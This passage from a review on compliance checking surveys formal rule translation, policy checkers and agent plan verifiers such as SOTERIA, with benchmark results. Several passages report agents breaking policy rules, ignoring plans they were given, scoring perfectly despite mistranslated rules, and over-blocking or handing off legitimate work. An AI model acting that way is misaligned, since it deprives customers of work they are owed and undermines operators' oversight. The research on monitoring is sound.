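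DCR graphs have gone further into practice than most of the systems in the review. *DisCoveR* (2020) reports that the software that runs them is part of WorkZone, a case-management product used by more than 70% of Danish central government institutions. That percentage counts every institution that uses WorkZone, whether or not it runs its procedures as DCR graphs.

López and Hildebrandt make the stronger claim that DCR technology has reached readiness level 9 and that Danish government institutions use it widely. This would put it above all 46 systems they graded, which did not include DCR because none of their own papers ended up in the sample. The claim may well be right, but it comes from people with a stake in the technology. Hildebrandt co-invented DCR graphs, and DCR Solutions, which sells the tools, grew out of their research project. They also give no figures on how often caseworkers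 broke the rules before and after adopting it, so the claim is evidence that DCR is used but doesn't show whether it improved compliance.

*Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) reports that DCR graphs become hard to understand and manage beyond 20–30 activities, though grouping activities that share rules helps. Even an agent with few tools could exceed this limit, because its policy may need several activities for each tool, such as asking for a refund, approving it and paying it. The software also cannot yet explain why an activity is unavailable. Its developers plan to add these explanations, which an agent would need to repair a rejected plan.

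### Whether the picture has changed since 2017

In the 2018 survey *Are We Done with Business Process Compliance*, Hashmi, Governatori and colleagues asked whether researchers were proposing fewer new methods each year because they had solved the problem. They concluded that it was still unsolved. Loops in workflows remained difficult, people still had to repair most violations by hand, and there was little research on keeping rules and workflows consistent when either changed. Evidence was also lacking that visual rule languages helped the lawyers and business analysts they were meant for.

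The survey covers 79 papers, and its search stopped in December 2015, almost two years before López and Hildebrandt's. It also excluded industry case studies and papers with fewer than five citations, so it is a poor guide to what companies use. In one comparison of seven rule systems, only PCL could express every type of norm on the list. PCL is partly Governatori's own work, so this comparison also needs independent confirmation.

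About a third of the papers that Hashmi and colleagues selected cover checks during execution, compared with four of the 46 in López and Hildebrandt's later review. Much of the difference probably arises because López and Hildebrandt accepted only studies with a formal model and a connection to legal texts. Researchers had evidently built many run-time checks, but few were based on laws.

*A Mashup based Framework for Business Process Compliance Checking* describes a project to build a compliance system for a real organization, whose needs existing approaches met only in part. Most of them handled only certain types of rules, worked only before or only during execution, or could read data only from particular kinds of systems. An organization that wanted to check both its process designs and its running cases would have needed several tools. The paper therefore presents a framework that covers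 both stages.

These later projects suggest that the old obstacles remain despite wider use. The Turin researchers still wrote their rules by hand in 2021. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* reports that in 2026 the existing tools for turning text into DCR graphs still ignored data. They therefore could not pick up a rule such as R1, which depends on an amount. Those tools use early language models, and the developers intend to try modern ones. The most visible progress is commercial, with an established product bringing DCR software into Danish government.

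### Errors, comparisons and prevented breaches

A company deciding whether to trust a checker most needs to know its error rate. Measuring it would require lawyers to judge a few hundred traces without seeing the software's results, and researchers to count the breaches the software missed and the compliant traces it rejected. The Australian trial comes closest to such a test, but it looked only at problems the software had already found. The dozen lawyers Governatori consulted about his privacy example all judged the same invented case. Legal texts are sometimes ambiguous on purpose, so the lawyers in a proper test would disagree with each other on some traces. Their rate of disagreement would show how much accuracy one could reasonably expect from software.

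Comparisons between tools are also missing. López and Hildebrandt found no shared set of test cases, and almost no process outside banking appears in more than one study. Even the banking examples differ between studies. López and Hildebrandt propose building a benchmark from a widely applicable law, with workflows, traces, examples of compliant and noncompliant behaviour, and the expected consequences of each. The GDPR would suit this because it affects many industries, and published decisions and fines already provide verdicts on real cases.

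The number of breaches a check prevents is the hardest thing to measure. None of the 46 studies followed an organization over a long period to find out. A before-and-after comparison would be difficult to interpret, since a company that buys a compliance checker is probably also training its staff and rewriting its procedures. A more convincing study would introduce the checker in randomly chosen branches first and have auditors examine a sample of cases from every branch without knowing which branches have it.

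Agent researchers can run this experiment far more easily. They can test an agent with and without a check on the same simulated customers, as often as they like, and count the breaches. But if the check and the scoring use the same formal rules, and a clause was mistranslated into those rules, an agent can break the policy and still get a perfect score. People who read the original policy therefore have to do some of the scoring.

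## Turning policy documents into formal rules

In most of the workflow studies, people wrote the formal rules by hand. This is slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder gets through only four or five pages of law a day. Language models are much faster and cheaper. In *ActPlane* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.5 turned 607 written policies for AI agents into enforceable rules at $0.028 each, compared with roughly $11 for a rule written by a software engineer. All 607 compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. However, a rule that compiles is well formed but can still forbid the wrong thing.

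### From a clause to a formula

A person or a language model must take the same five steps to turn a policy document into formal rules. R1, which requires a manager's approval for refunds over €500, illustrates these steps.

The first step is to pick out the clauses that bind the agent, because a handbook also contains background and duties for other people. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) translated Virginia's driving laws into temporal logic. One section on speeding in school zones also covers fines, where the signs go and who supplies them, but the system kept only the speed limit. In the retailer's handbook, R1 binds the agent, but a sentence telling managers to answer within a day does not.

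The next step is to settle what ambiguous words mean. "Refund" in R1 could mean a single payment or the total paid back on one order, and only the retailer can decide which. Suppose it chooses the total, and also decides that a manager's approval of €620 does not cover a later increase to €900.

Each term then needs a matching tool or data field. "Pay" becomes a call to the payment tool, with an order number and an amount. "Approve" becomes a result from the approval tool that names the order, the amount and the approver, and "manager" becomes a job title in the staff directory. The agent's own statement that a manager has approved should not count as approval. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a system that compiles policies into checks on tool calls, accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages.

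With the terms fixed, the fourth step is to write the formula. For every order *o* and every total *t* above €500:

¬*pay_to*(*o*, *t*) W *approve*(*o*, *t*)

Here *pay_to*(*o*, *t*) is true when a payment brings the total refunded on order *o* to *t*, and *approve*(*o*, *t*) is true when a manager has approved at least *t* for that order. A plausible mistranslation is

¬*pay_over_500* W *approve*

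This looks like R1, but a single approval unlocks every later payment, including payments on other orders.

Finally, someone tests the formula on traces whose correct verdict they already know:

| Trace | R1 as the retailer reads it | Faithful formula | Mistranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve €620 on order 17, pay it | obeyed | passes | passes |
| pay €620 on order 17, then get approval | broken | fails | fails |
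| approve €620 on order 17, pay €900 on order 18 | broken | fails | passes |
| pay €310 twice on order 17, no approval | broken | fails | passes |
| approve €620 on order 17, pay €900 on it | broken | fails | passes |

The first two traces are the obvious tests, and the mistranslated rule gives the correct result for both. To expose the error, a tester has to think to try a second order, a refund paid in parts, or a payment larger than the manager approved.

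### Fidelity and coverage

Fidelity is whether a formal rule has the same meaning as the policy clause it represents. Coverage is the share of a policy's clauses that have a formal rule the checker can evaluate from what it can observe. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes two duties of a translator, which are to write a rule for every relevant requirement and to include only rules that a requirement justifies.

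Suppose the retailer adds a sixth rule:

- **R6.** Treat upset customers with good judgement.

No formula can determine from tool calls whether the agent has obeyed R6, because tool calls contain order numbers and amounts, while the signs that a customer is upset are in the conversation. Even the full transcript might not be enough, since two experienced managers could read it and disagree. A translator who wanted to cover everything might write "if the customer complains twice, send a €10 voucher". A checker could easily check that rule, but it would be a new policy that the retailer hadn't adopted.

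If the checker can see orders, approvals, dates, inspection reports and fraud reviews, it can decide R1 to R5, so it covers five of the six clauses. If the retailer keeps no inspection reports, and the only evidence of a fault is what customers write, the checker can no longer decide R3. It also can't decide R2, because a fault is the exception to the 30-day limit, or R4, because the deadline applies only when a refund is due. Losing this one data field reduces coverage to two clauses, R1 and R5.

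Coverage does not depend on fidelity, so it stays at five out of six even if the mistranslation of R1 replaces the faithful version. Conversely, a company could translate R1 perfectly, ignore the rest of its policy, and truthfully report that every formal rule it has is correct. A claim that software has "formalized the policy" is therefore hard to interpret without figures for both coverage and fidelity.

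### How accurately language models translate

Published accuracy figures vary widely with the text and the target language. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, had the right meaning. Horner and colleagues used a fine-tuned GPT-4o to write telecommunications rules, and it did much better, but 16 of the experts' 52 rules still had no full match in its output.

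The experts' rules are an imperfect standard. One clause gives information rights both to customers who are unhappy with the time a complaint will take and to those who want urgent treatment. The experts wrote rules only for the first group, so when some models wrote rules for both, the scoring counted the extra ones as errors. Horner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act into rules. They agreed in meaning on about 3% of rules when they worked independently, and on 26% to 53% after they settled on common terms. A model that matches one expert's rules 70% of the time may be close to the limit of what such a score can measure.

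Longer texts are much harder to translate into formulas. Saha and colleagues had two models, each at two settings, translate robot instructions averaging nine words and sections of Virginia's driving law averaging 273 words. All four formulas had the same meaning for 86.7% of the instructions but only 25.0% of the legal sections. Their system then shows the models example traces on which their formulas differ, uses other model calls to judge which traces the text allows, and has the formulas rewritten. This produced stable formulas for 107 of 108 sections, though one of those formulas was trivially true.

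To test the other 106 formulas, they took a shortest trace that each one forbids and asked people whether it breaks the law. It did in 89 cases. This test can expose a formula that forbids something legal, but a formula that allows too much can easily pass. The most common limitation was missing vocabulary. For example, a section listing several kinds of aggressive driving, such as speeding and following too closely, became a ban on the single term *ego_aggressive_driving*, so whoever decides when that term is true has to do most of the legal interpretation.

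When models extract rules from company policies for agents, they make a different kind of mistake, writing some rules that cannot work. Yu and colleagues used a 26-billion-parameter open model to extract candidate rules from the τ²-bench policies, and their software repaired or rejected 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones for this reason. For example, "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before read-only calls such as checking a flight's status. A stronger model made fewer such mistakes, but six of its 91 candidates still referred to an argument that the tool does not have. The 37% and 13% exclude rules that work but mean the wrong thing, so they understate how often extracted rules fail to match the policy.

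### Amazon's policy checker

Amazon sells the most developed commercial system of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), which An, Bayless and colleagues describe in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. ARc tests whether a chatbot's answers follow from a written policy. It does not check agent plans, but it also has to translate the policy into formal rules.

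ARc first splits the policy into short passages. A language model translates each passage into typed variables and logical rules, and software merges variables that appear to mean the same thing. Experts can then inspect and correct the variables and rules. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into the policy's vocabulary. A solver compares the translations, and at the strictest setting ARc continues only if all three agree. The solver then determines whether the answer follows from the rules.

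An and colleagues' headline result for ARc is 99.4% soundness, which they define as the share of all decisions that are not wrongful approvals. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%. ARc approved 169 of 1,131 valid answers (14.9%) and ten of 558 invalid ones, so about one in 18 of its approvals was wrong. A panel of three language-model judges with no formal rules approved 366 valid answers and 30 invalid ones, so about one in 13 was wrong. ARc's approvals were more reliable than the panel's, but by a smaller margin than a reader might expect from the 99.4% figure.

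Nobody had corrected the formal policies in that test. In a smaller study of an airline's refund policy, with 62 test questions, expert corrections reduced wrongful approvals from two to zero and raised the share of valid answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. The corrections took several person-hours. One concerned the airline's rule that passengers get no refund if their flight operated and they did not travel on it. The automatic translation had failed to connect this rule to an exception for passengers denied boarding, which appeared elsewhere in the document. R2 and R3 make this kind of mistake likely, although the study is small and the experts had seen about two thirds of the questions while making corrections.

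### Proofs about the checker

A formal rule still has to become a running program, and that step can also introduce mistakes. In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a specification of each policy rule in Lean (a language for machine-checked proofs), a program that checks whether the rule is followed, and a proof that the program matches the specification. Lean checks the proof, so people only need to check that the specification matches the policy.

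A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 32.17% by itself on a version of τ²-bench's telecom tasks in which the agent operates all the tools. With the Lean checkers it scored 83.77%, close to the 87.70% it reached with Python checkers that people had validated. Proof can apparently replace most of the work of validating the checking code, but it cannot show that the specification has the same meaning as the policy.

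The scores are also poor evidence of how faithfully the checkers follow the policy. Both set-ups included checks derived from past runs and from the task prompt, and Python checkers based on the policy alone reached only 42.11%. In one case, the policy allowed a customer to add "at most 2GB" of data, but the benchmark required exactly 2GB. Bhat and colleagues treat the policy as incomplete and add the stricter rule. This raises the score, but a company with the original wording would have a checker that rejects requests its policy permits. They warn that building checkers may require repeated changes to the policy, which seems the right remedy if the policy's owner agrees to each change.

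### What the safeguards miss

The mistranslation of R1, in which any approval unlocks any payment, shows what the usual safeguards can catch.

Comparing several independent translations would catch this error if one model included the order number and another left it out. The solver could then produce the trace with orders 17 and 18 so that a reviewer could decide which formula is right. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses such disagreements to find ambiguous wording in medical-device requirements. But if every model omits the order number, the formulas agree and the comparison gives no warning. Saha and colleagues accept this risk because in their tests the models were much more likely to agree on a right answer than on a wrong one. ARc has a related gap because its three translations cover only the question and answer, so they cannot correct an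 error in the stored policy.

The solver also has to compare the formulas' meanings. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example in which a translation reverses ">" to "<" and the solver still finds the formula satisfiable. A rule requiring approval for refunds *under* €500 would therefore pass a satisfiability check, just as R1 does.

One way to check a formal rule without a reference formula is to translate it back into prose and then formalize it again. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Models translated each rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again, and a solver checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. If they were not, a model identified the step that had failed and repaired it. When a separate language model measured the change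 in meaning, rules that still failed after repair had changed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed.

Amrollahi and colleagues point out that the two formulas can agree and both be wrong. The bad version of R1 would probably pass this check. It becomes "a refund over €500 requires prior approval" in English, which translates back to the same formula. A manager who compared that sentence with R1 would probably accept it too, because readers assume the approval is for that refund. ARc shows reviewers English that software generates from fixed templates. This English is stiffer, but a sentence such as "if some approval exists, then any payment is allowed" makes the mistake visible.

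Generated tests work better here if they include several orders. ARc has a solver produce cases from the formal policy, along with the verdict the rules imply, and a person decides whether each verdict is right. These tests cannot reveal a clause that has no formula, because the solver works only from the formal policy. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends adding mutation tests, in which developers introduce an error into a rule and see whether any test fails. Deleting the order number from the faithful R1 would show whether the test set ever involves two orders.

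Yu and colleagues replay their rules over recorded conversations in which the agent had no guard. One rule from their development work would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in successful runs, a clear sign that it was wrong. Replay can find rules that block legitimate work, but it misses rules that are too weak, because those block nothing. In a separate test of their system on a travel agent, an attacker wrote to a calendar because the compiled rule was weaker than the policy clause it came from.

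Reviewers who know the business and read carefully can catch any of these mistakes, but they may have a lot to read. ARc turned one 274-page document into 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. At two minutes a rule, reading the rules once would take about 49 hours. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* links every clause to its rules and every rule to its clause, which makes omissions easier to find because reviewers can see which clauses have no rule.

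Reviewing one clause at a time still misses errors in how clauses work together. In the telecommunications code, a company may close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models that Horner and colleagues tested created a term for this compliance but never used it when translating those other clauses, so the permission could never take effect, even though each translation looked reasonable by itself. Reviewers need to follow a few complete cases, such as the late refund for the faulty coffee machine, through all the rules together.

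### Norms already in workflow diagrams

An organization that has drawn its procedures as BPMN diagrams may be able to extract formal rules from them instead of from written policies. *Extracting ODRL Policies from Business Process Models* (Manab, Quaranta and colleagues, 2026) derives duties, permissions and prohibitions from a diagram's structure and expresses them in ODRL, a standard language for machine-readable policies.

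The main test is to remove one task from the diagram and check whether any route to an end remains. If none does, the task is a duty. Otherwise, the task is optional, and the first task on an optional branch becomes a permission. Waiting points become prohibitions. For example, if the diagram shows the clerk waiting for the manager's answer before paying, the clerk is forbidden to pay until the answer arrives. A task that belongs to one participant is forbidden to the others.

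The method uses no language model, which avoids invented vocabulary. It produced valid policies for all five test diagrams, which were small, with 7 to 30 nodes each. ODRL has no loops, so a restaurant's repeated calls to a guest became a single duty.

A larger limitation is that a diagram shows how an organization works, which may differ from what its policy requires. The retailer's fast track lets clerks pay long-standing customers before a manager approves. Extraction would produce norms that permit this payment and require approval afterwards, even though the payment breaches R1. Checking the diagram against norms extracted from it would also be pointless, because the diagram would nearly always pass. Extracted norms are more useful as a first draft of the rules for an agent that takes over an existing procedure. Comparing them with the written policy would also show the retailer where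 its practice departs from that policy.

### Vague clauses

Some policy wording is unclear by mistake. The airline in the ARc study offers a possible refund for delays of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight also qualify. The airline presumably meant one or the other, and clarifying which helps staff and customers as well as software. The same is true of "refund" in R1.

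R6 is different because its author probably chose "good judgement" on purpose. Nobody can list in advance every way a customer might be upset or every sensible response, so the clause leaves the decision to the person who can see the situation. Replacing it with a rule that offers a voucher after two complaints gives the decision to whoever writes the formula, perhaps an engineer who has never dealt with a customer. Law divides responsibility in a similar way. Horner and colleagues note that every encoding is an interpretation, and that in some legal systems only courts can give an authoritative one.

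There are still good reasons to make policies precise. Customers in similar situations should get similar treatment, and a vague rule gives an agent little guidance. A vague rule can also make a checker too strict. One safety benchmark that Bhat and colleagues used includes a warning against calling tools before obtaining "the necessary information", and their checkers erred on the side of caution, sometimes blocking legitimate calls.

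A formal rule can also look precise while misstating the policy. Virginia requires drivers to pull over for an emergency vehicle "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit". Saha and colleagues' system translated this as "eventually", in a formula they present as an example of the system's strengths. A driver who ignores the siren and pulls over an hour later satisfies that formula. A fixed limit of ten seconds would be stricter but wrong whenever the road is blocked. The permitted delay depends on current conditions, so checking the rule requires assessing them, whichever temporal operator the formula uses.

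Language models can make that assessment. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) compiles a policy into ordinary code that asks a small model narrow questions, such as whether a customer is upset, and combines the answers by explicit logic. To find mistakes, other models generate cases in which the program and the policy are likely to differ, and a stronger model labels them. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that this method gives up formal guarantees in order to handle policies that no solver accepts. A company could reasonably use the method for R6, as long as it reports those verdicts separately from the proofs about R1.

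If wording is unclear and its author would want to fix it, the translator should ask about it. If the wording was deliberately left open to allow discretion, it should stay, and the checker should report the clause as uncovered. The 1986 British nationality program similarly attached "if he is of good character" to its answer. The retailer can still set firm limits on that discretion, for example by stating that good judgement never justifies a payment to an account under fraud review. It also needs to decide whether R6 can override R2. If an upset customer may receive a late refund for undamaged goods, the checker's verdict on R2 also becomes a matter of judgement.

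Finally, the retailer may not want to give an agent the same discretion as an experienced clerk. It could adopt a separate rule requiring the agent to transfer upset customers to a person. A checker can confirm that a plan includes the transfer, but a model still has to recognize which customers are upset.

### When the policy changes

Suppose the retailer lowers the limit in R1 from €500 to €300 on 1 March. Editing the formula takes seconds, but it is harder to handle a €400 refund that a customer requested on 27 February if the plan passed its check on 28 February and payment is due on 2 March. The new policy has to specify whether the request date or the payment date determines which limit applies. Either way, the agent needs to submit unfinished plans for another check.

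Running the whole document through a language model again after every edit is inexpensive, but it could alter rules whose clauses had not changed. Horner and colleagues got different outputs from the same prompt even with a fixed random seed and the lowest randomness setting. It is safer to keep the link from each rule to its clause, retranslate only the edited clause and any that refer to it, and rerun all the tests.

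A solver can also show what an edit to a rule changes. Saha and colleagues turn two candidate formulas into automata and subtract one from the other to find traces on which the formulas differ. Doing the same with the old and new versions of a rule would give the policy's owner concrete examples, such as "a €400 refund without approval used to pass and now fails". If an example surprises the owner, either the edit or its translation is wrong.

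Rules can also go out of date even if the policy stays the same. If engineers rename the payment tool's *amount* field or start recording it in cents, the formula for R1 no longer matches the tool's data. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* therefore treats facts about tools, message roles and result fields as assumptions that developers must validate separately. The retailer should repeat that validation whenever a tool changes.

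*PolicyBank* (2026), which keeps policies in ordinary language, explores whether an agent with a structured memory can use feedback to improve its understanding of a policy, without anyone editing rules by hand. Using the same approach in a formal checker would let the agent influence the rules that constrain it. For example, an agent that customers often praise for quick refunds might learn to interpret R2 generously. The agent's experience is still useful for finding gaps in the rules, so it could propose changes for the policy's owner to accept or reject.

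## Verifying an agent's whole plan before its first action

Once the retailer has formal rules, it also needs a plan that software can read. A note such as "confirm the fault, get approval, refund her" doesn't specify what the agent will do if the manager refuses. A plan format that can't express such details limits what a check can establish. Researchers have tried flat lists of steps, state models built from prose, and branching programs with conditions.

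### Lists of steps and models built from prose

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) checks plans written as flat lists. It helps people plan everyday tasks, such as a week's appointments or a dinner party. GPT-4 extracts the rules from a user's request, fits each one to a template for a temporal formula, and translates the result back into English for the user to approve. It also writes the plan and converts it into input for a model checker. If the plan breaks a rule, GPT-4 gets up to two more attempts.

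A plan written as a list of steps allows only one trace, so it is easy to check. But a list can't branch, so a refund plan in this form has to assume that the manager approves.

Users can also set how strict each rule is, and the checker is more likely to include stricter rules in a given check. This suits a preference for morning meetings, but a retailer could not set R1 to 50%, because the checker would sometimes skip the rule and let some unapproved refunds through.

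Some of the templates are doubtful too. For example, the rule that a cook must mix the ingredients before browning the meatballs becomes G(¬*brown* U *mix*). Taken literally, this requires that at every step, including the one where the cook browns the meatballs, mixing is either happening or still to come, so it rejects the correct order unless *mix* stays true once the mixing is done.

Lee and colleagues tested the system with 12 people, who rated its plans and usefulness higher than those of GPT-4 alone. The researchers did not count how many plans broke a rule, so the study provides evidence about users' experience but not about compliance.

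*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a plan written in prose. A language model turns it into a Kripke structure, a graph in which each node is a possible state of the world, labelled with the facts that are true there. An action's preconditions become conditions on the arrows, and its effects change the facts. Unlike a bare list of actions, this structure lets the checker discover that a step will fail when the agent reaches it. Kripke structures can branch, but here a counter makes the actions happen in the order the prose lists them. The experiment checks the formula F *goal*, which means that the plan eventually reaches its goal, so it does not involve any prohibitions.

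With GPT-5, the method judged 95.9% of plans correctly, excluding the 6.9% for which the model checker returned no verdict. When Ramani and colleagues asked GPT-5 directly whether each plan was valid, it was right 99.6% of the time and took a third as long. GPT-4o was also more accurate without the formal method, at 80.4% compared with 52.1%.

These puzzles were fairly simple, and asking a model gives no guarantee that it will judge the next plan correctly. Still, the result shows how much translating a plan can weaken verification. A proof about a Kripke structure applies to the plan only if the structure matches it, and some of GPT-5's structures passed the check without fully capturing the plan's intended meaning. An agent that writes its plan in a formal language from the start avoids this problem.

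### A plan as a branching program

SOTERIA requires this. Its planner, a language model, writes each plan in a small programming language that resembles Python. The plan describes SOTERIA's graph of conditional steps, formally a guarded transition system. Its nodes are stages of the work, and a guard is the condition on an arrow, which can use any data collected so far. The airline plan that cancels a reservation without checking for flown flights looks like this:

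| Stage | Tool call | Next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | get the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | calculate the hours since booking | Check rules |
| Check rules | none | Cancel if 24 hours or less, otherwise Not permitted |
| Cancel | cancel the reservation | Done |

The plan has two endings, *Done* and *Not permitted*. It covers both answers to the question about hours, although nobody knows the answer when the planner writes the plan.

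Some decisions are hard to write as guards, such as which flight suits the customer best. The plan can leave such a choice to a language model if it includes a condition the answer must meet, for example that every chosen flight has enough seats. The verifier checks the plan assuming the condition holds, and the software tests the condition when the answer arrives. If the model's answers keep failing the test, the plan stops.

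Plans cannot contain loops. The language has a command that repeats an action for each item in a list, so a plan can refund every faulty item on an order, but it cannot keep asking a manager until they answer.

### Tool contracts

The verifier's information about each tool comes from a contract, which gives a precondition for calling the tool and a postcondition for its result. For a payment tool, the precondition might be that the amount is positive and the payment method is valid, and the postcondition might be that the tool returns a confirmation number. SOTERIA uses a language model to draft the contracts from the tools' documentation, and people then correct them.

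A contract applies to one call at a time, so it can require that an amount be positive but not that a manager approved it in an earlier call. Rules like R1 therefore need separate formulas about the whole trace.

The verifier treats postconditions as facts, so a wrong one can let a faulty plan pass. If the contract for the approval tool states that the manager approves, for example, a plan with no branch for a refusal will pass. This is the mistake of labelling the task *Get approval* with the effect *approved*, and here it would affect every plan that uses the tool. SOTERIA partly guards against this by testing each postcondition after the tool has run and aborting the task if it is false, but by then the call has already happened.

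### The three checks

The verifier moves through the plan and keeps a symbolic state at each stage, a formula that describes everything that could be true there. If Σ is the symbolic state before a step, *g* the step's guard and *Q* the postcondition of the tool it calls, the state afterwards is

Σ ∧ *g* ∧ *Q*.

When several arrows lead to the same stage, the verifier joins their formulas with "or". In the cancellation plan, the state at *Check rules* is that the agent has a reservation and knows its age in hours. The state at *Cancel* adds the condition that the age is at most 24 hours. One formula covers every possible reservation, so the verifier doesn't have to try them one by one.

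For the contract check, the verifier must prove Σ ∧ *g* → *P* for each tool call, where *P* is the tool's precondition. This means the call will meet its precondition whatever route the agent took and whatever it found.

The progress check looks for places where the plan could get stuck. Each stage must be reachable, meaning Σ is not a contradiction. At least one guard must also be true whenever the agent arrives, which is written Σ → (*g*₁ ∨ … ∨ *g*ₙ). The cancellation plan passes because every number is either at most 24 or more than 24. If the planner had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", the plan would fail because a booking exactly 24 hours old would satisfy neither guard.

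To check the policies, the verifier tracks the agent's actions with a step counter, a log of calls (with arguments and results) for each tool the policies mention, and a record of which tools' results contributed to each variable. These records are used only in the proof and don't exist when the plan runs. At every point where the plan can end, the verifier must show that all the policy formulas hold for every log that could have led there.

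Under the rule about flown flights, every call that cancels a reservation must come after a call that checked the same reservation for flown flights and returned "none flown". On the route to *Done*, the cancellation log has one entry and the log of flown-flight checks has none, so the formula is false and the verifier rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool.

The planner then gets a message with the name of the broken rule and advice on how to fix that type of mistake. The plan needs both the missing call and a guard that allows *Cancel* only if the call returns "none flown", because it could also return "some flown". He et al. allow eight retries. If no attempt passes every check, the agent proceeds with the best partly verified plan, and its prompt includes a warning for each rule that the verifier could not prove.

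The record of data origins lets the verifier check rules such as "the refund amount must come from the customer's reservation". However, it labels each value only with the tool it came from, not the specific call. Suppose a plan looks up reservations A and B and then refunds A with B's amount. The formula holds because the plan looked up A and the amount came from a lookup, even though it came from the wrong reservation. The earlier matching problem therefore also applies to data. The airline rules in the evaluation avoid it by comparing values directly.

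### Reusable sub-plans

A customer who wants to cancel and get a refund needs two standard procedures. If the planner has to write both out in full, it has more chances to make a mistake. SOTERIA therefore keeps a library of verified sub-plans, each with its own contract, that a plan can call like tools. Under its contract, the cancellation sub-plan either cancels the reservation or leaves it unchanged.

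Plans were much more likely to pass verification when the planner could use sub-plans. In an airline test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed all the checks within the retry limit with sub-plans available, 33 of them on the first attempt. Without sub-plans, 38 of 60 passed, 14 of them on the first attempt. Sub-plans also made the remaining errors easier to repair. Most were faulty syntax, whereas plans written from scratch tended to keep breaking the same policy rule, which takes a redesign to fix.

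This saves work only because the verifier checks each sub-plan's contract and not its internal steps. The verifier could therefore miss a breach of R1 if R1 limits the total refund on an order. If two sub-plans each refund €310, for example, the verifier can't check their total against the limit unless the contracts state the amounts.

### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on the 50 airline and 114 retail tasks that Barres and colleagues published, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs involving files, documents and terminal commands. They wrote 24 formulas for the airline tasks, 33 for the retail tasks and 41 for Toolathlon. Each set took a few hours to write. Four models ran every task with SOTERIA, with no guard, and with each of three existing guards, which either use a second model to judge each call or check it against rules.

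In the results below, a task counts as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a formal rule. The first figure in each pair is the best result without SOTERIA, whether or not the agent had another guard, and the second is the result with SOTERIA.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
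| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

The four models broke between 11 and 29 formulas in the airline tasks when run without a guard, and none on any benchmark when run with SOTERIA.

Opus improved most in retail, mainly because it completed more of the changes customers needed rather than because the guard blocked bad calls. Without the guard, it often gathered all the right information but then transferred the customer to a human, and it made the needed change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one. With a plan that listed which tools to call and when, this rose to 100%. The models ran at low reasoning effort, so the plan may partly have replaced reasoning that this setting discouraged, and agents that reason more might gain less.

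The results on Toolathlon are much weaker. Unguarded, Opus finished 13 of the 43 tasks, but only five without breaking a rule. With SOTERIA, it finished eight, all without breaking a rule. A company would have to decide whether completing three more tasks compliantly is worth completing five fewer overall.

SOTERIA raised the average cost of an airline task from $0.32 to $0.80 for Opus and from $0.02 to $0.13 for Gemini, because it writes new plans as the conversation develops. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, the cost per task for Opus fell from $0.97 to $0.43. Median planning time per turn was under three seconds for every model, and planning took less than eight seconds in 99% of turns.

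SOTERIA's advantage over simpler guards in task success is not always clear. He et al. ran the airline tasks five more times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three retries instead of eight. SOTERIA averaged 50.8% success and the best rule-based monitor averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. SOTERIA still had no violations, while the monitor averaged 4.4 per run.

### Why verified plans still led to violations

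To find out which parts of the system mattered, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the airline tasks. The table also includes the unguarded agents from the main test.

| Set-up | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 29 | 34% | 25 | 28% |
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| + verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
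| + sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| + monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying the plans removed three violations for each model. That could easily be chance, since unguarded GPT-5.4-mini's violation count had a standard deviation of about four between runs. Planning without verification reduced GPT-5.4-mini's violations more than adding verification did, but it didn't reduce Gemini's. The monitor then removed every remaining violation.

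Violations still occur despite the proofs because some plans never pass every check, and the agent is free to ignore the ones that do. Agents ignoring verified plans is probably the larger cause. With sub-plans, only three of GPT-5.4-mini's 68 plans remained unverified, which seems too few to explain 12 violations.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write a plan and then carry out the task with the plan in view. On three of the four benchmarks, the agents completed all the steps in the declared order in 12–45% of runs. They followed longer plans less often. In a simulated household, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, but 5–21% of those with six or seven.

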